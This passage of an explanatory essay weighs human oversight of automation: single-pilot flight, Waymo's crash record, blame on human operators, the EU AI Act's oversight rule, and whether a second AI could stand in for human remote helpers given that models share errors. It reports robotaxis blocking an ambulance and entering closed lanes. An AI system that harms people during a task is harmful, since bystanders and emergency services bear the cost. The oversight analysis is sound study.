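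EASA called single-pilot flying "not foreseeable in the next decade", AFM reported. Before reconsidering, the agency wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Airbus responded that pilots would "remain at the heart of operations".

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further and doubts whether anyone could ever manage the new threats adequately. Its members have jobs at stake, and EASA's finding doesn't settle that broader question because it concerns current cockpits. The finding does put the burden of proof on those who want a smaller crew. That burden is hard to meet, partly because nobody has measured how often a second pilot saves a flight. It is still reasonable to require evidence before removing part of an arrangement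 with a very good record, even though having three pilots did not save Air France 447.

### Waymo's crash record

Robotaxis already run without a person at the controls, and their crash record is the best evidence that removing that person can work on open roads. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to federal regulators with police records of human crashes in the same areas. It adjusts the human injury figure upwards because people don't report about a third of injury crashes, and it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

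*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the independent study that found 68% fewer crashes, used a different method. It reviewed reports of 977 incidents involving driverless and test vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including 64 crashes of Waymos without a driver. The choice of which incidents to keep was subjective, and the study relied on Waymo's mileage figures. But both methods found a large reduction, so the adjustments are unlikely to explain it.

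The size of the reduction is less certain. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' institute that ran the study, puts it at 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures count different kinds of crash and use different comparison groups. Teoh and colleagues included drivers from the wider urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to busy districts, where people probably crash more often.

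Critics raise several other limits:

- About half the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Waymo answers that crashes with airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by just as much.
- The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a fleet "safe".
- The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars kept entering closed lanes.
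- Other companies don't publish their mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman objected in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* to claims that its cars were already saving lives. Waymo has driven far more since then, but it agrees that it still has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes alone.

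None of these objections overturns the main finding. But Waymo itself says remote assistance is part of why it could expand safely, so the crash record supports removing the driver but doesn't support removing the helpers and crews.

### What a good average leaves out

A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a rare disaster. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, whereas human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. If a faulty update had caused another 500 in one afternoon, Waymo's total would still have been a third lower than that of human drivers. This is a serious argument for robotaxis, because people hurt by drunk drivers are hurt just as badly. But nobody could have predicted the disaster from the fleet's earlier average, and few cities would let the fleet back on the road the next day.

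Driving more miles provides little evidence about how a fleet handles city-wide emergencies, because each emergency tests the whole fleet only once. Crash statistics also omit harm that involves no crash, such as when a Waymo held up an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout, or when vehicles entered closed lanes in autumn 2026. Regulators had to judge those incidents from incident reports.

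A company could measure the helpers' contribution fairly easily by recording, for every question, what the car would have done without an answer, then having reviewers judge both the car's choice and the helper's. This would give the shares k and w in the formula above and show which types of question still need a person.

### Who answers for a failure

Some people argue that a human must stay in the chain so that someone is responsible, since a person can be punished, sued or dismissed and a machine can't. That person may then take the blame for decisions made elsewhere, despite having little control over the outcome. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Naughton's *Moral crumple zones* gives the pilots of Air France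 447 and the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe as examples.

The Tempe case largely fits the description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her distraction makes her partly to blame, but Uber had made her attention the car's main safeguard.

Ben Green makes a related criticism of laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require, so the requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts responsibility from the institution to the person overseeing the system. Green proposes that agencies show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works. The policies concerned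 government decisions such as sentencing and benefits, but the same test would suit remote assistance and Level 3 driving.

The best-known rule of this kind, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and halt it in a safe state. A system that sorts job applications is easier to halt safely than one in the middle of surgery. Warning overseers about overreliance may also achieve little, as Victor's test-track experiment suggests.

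Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety law, such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws.

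Responsibility doesn't require a person at the controls or at a screen. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the US Senate that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles "are the drivers", according to Highways News' *Waymo and Tesla defend AV safety record as US Congress examines standards*. California's new rules let police cite the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, according to Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026). This places responsibility on those who can change the software and staffing and decide whether to keep a fleet running. The need to hold someone responsible is a good reason to have people in charge of the company's operations, but a weak reason to keep a person in each chain of fallbacks.

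### A second AI in the person's place

A second AI could answer in a fraction of a second, would not get bored, and could handle hundreds of questions at once during a blackout. Its value as a backup depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first.

Suppose two AIs and a person each judge whether a lane is closed in the same 10,000 awkward scenes. Each AI misjudges about 100 scenes, and the person misjudges about 500. Whenever the AIs disagree, the person decides, and is wrong 5% of the time.

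| Arrangement | Questions for the person | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One AI decides | 0 | 100 |
| The person decides everything | 10,000 | 500 |
| The person settles disagreements, and the AIs share 60 of their errors | 80 | 64 |
| The person settles disagreements, and the AIs share one error | 198 | 11 |

The second AI removes about a third of the errors if the two AIs mostly err on the same scenes, and almost nine-tenths if they err independently, even though it is no more accurate. The person is the least accurate of the three but still useful for settling disagreements. A car could also do without the person by stopping at every disagreement, if stopping were safe, but it would then need someone, or a third system, to get it moving again.

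Evidence suggests that AI systems share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes on four-option questions would match a third of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI from a different model family audit their pipeline, but warned that the two models might still make similar errors.

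Language models' results on test questions are only a rough guide to driving software. Two driving systems with different sensors, training data and developers might share fewer errors than language models do, and a driving system might share even fewer with a simple monitor that has its own radar. Machines have already proved to be good backups for people when the danger is foreseen and the right response is known, such as when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. It is doubtful whether a second AI would help when the main system fails because the situation is new, since the situation may be just as new to the second AI.

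Developers could use records they already hold to test whether an AI could replace remote helpers. They could give both the scenes in which the main system went wrong, under the same time limit, and compare how many each gets right. The test would need to focus on these scenes because easy ones would dominate an overall accuracy score. The scenes would also need to date from after the AI's training, so that it could not have learned the answers. If the AI did better than the helpers and its errors didn't cluster in one kind of emergency, there would be little safety reason to keep a person handling such scenes.
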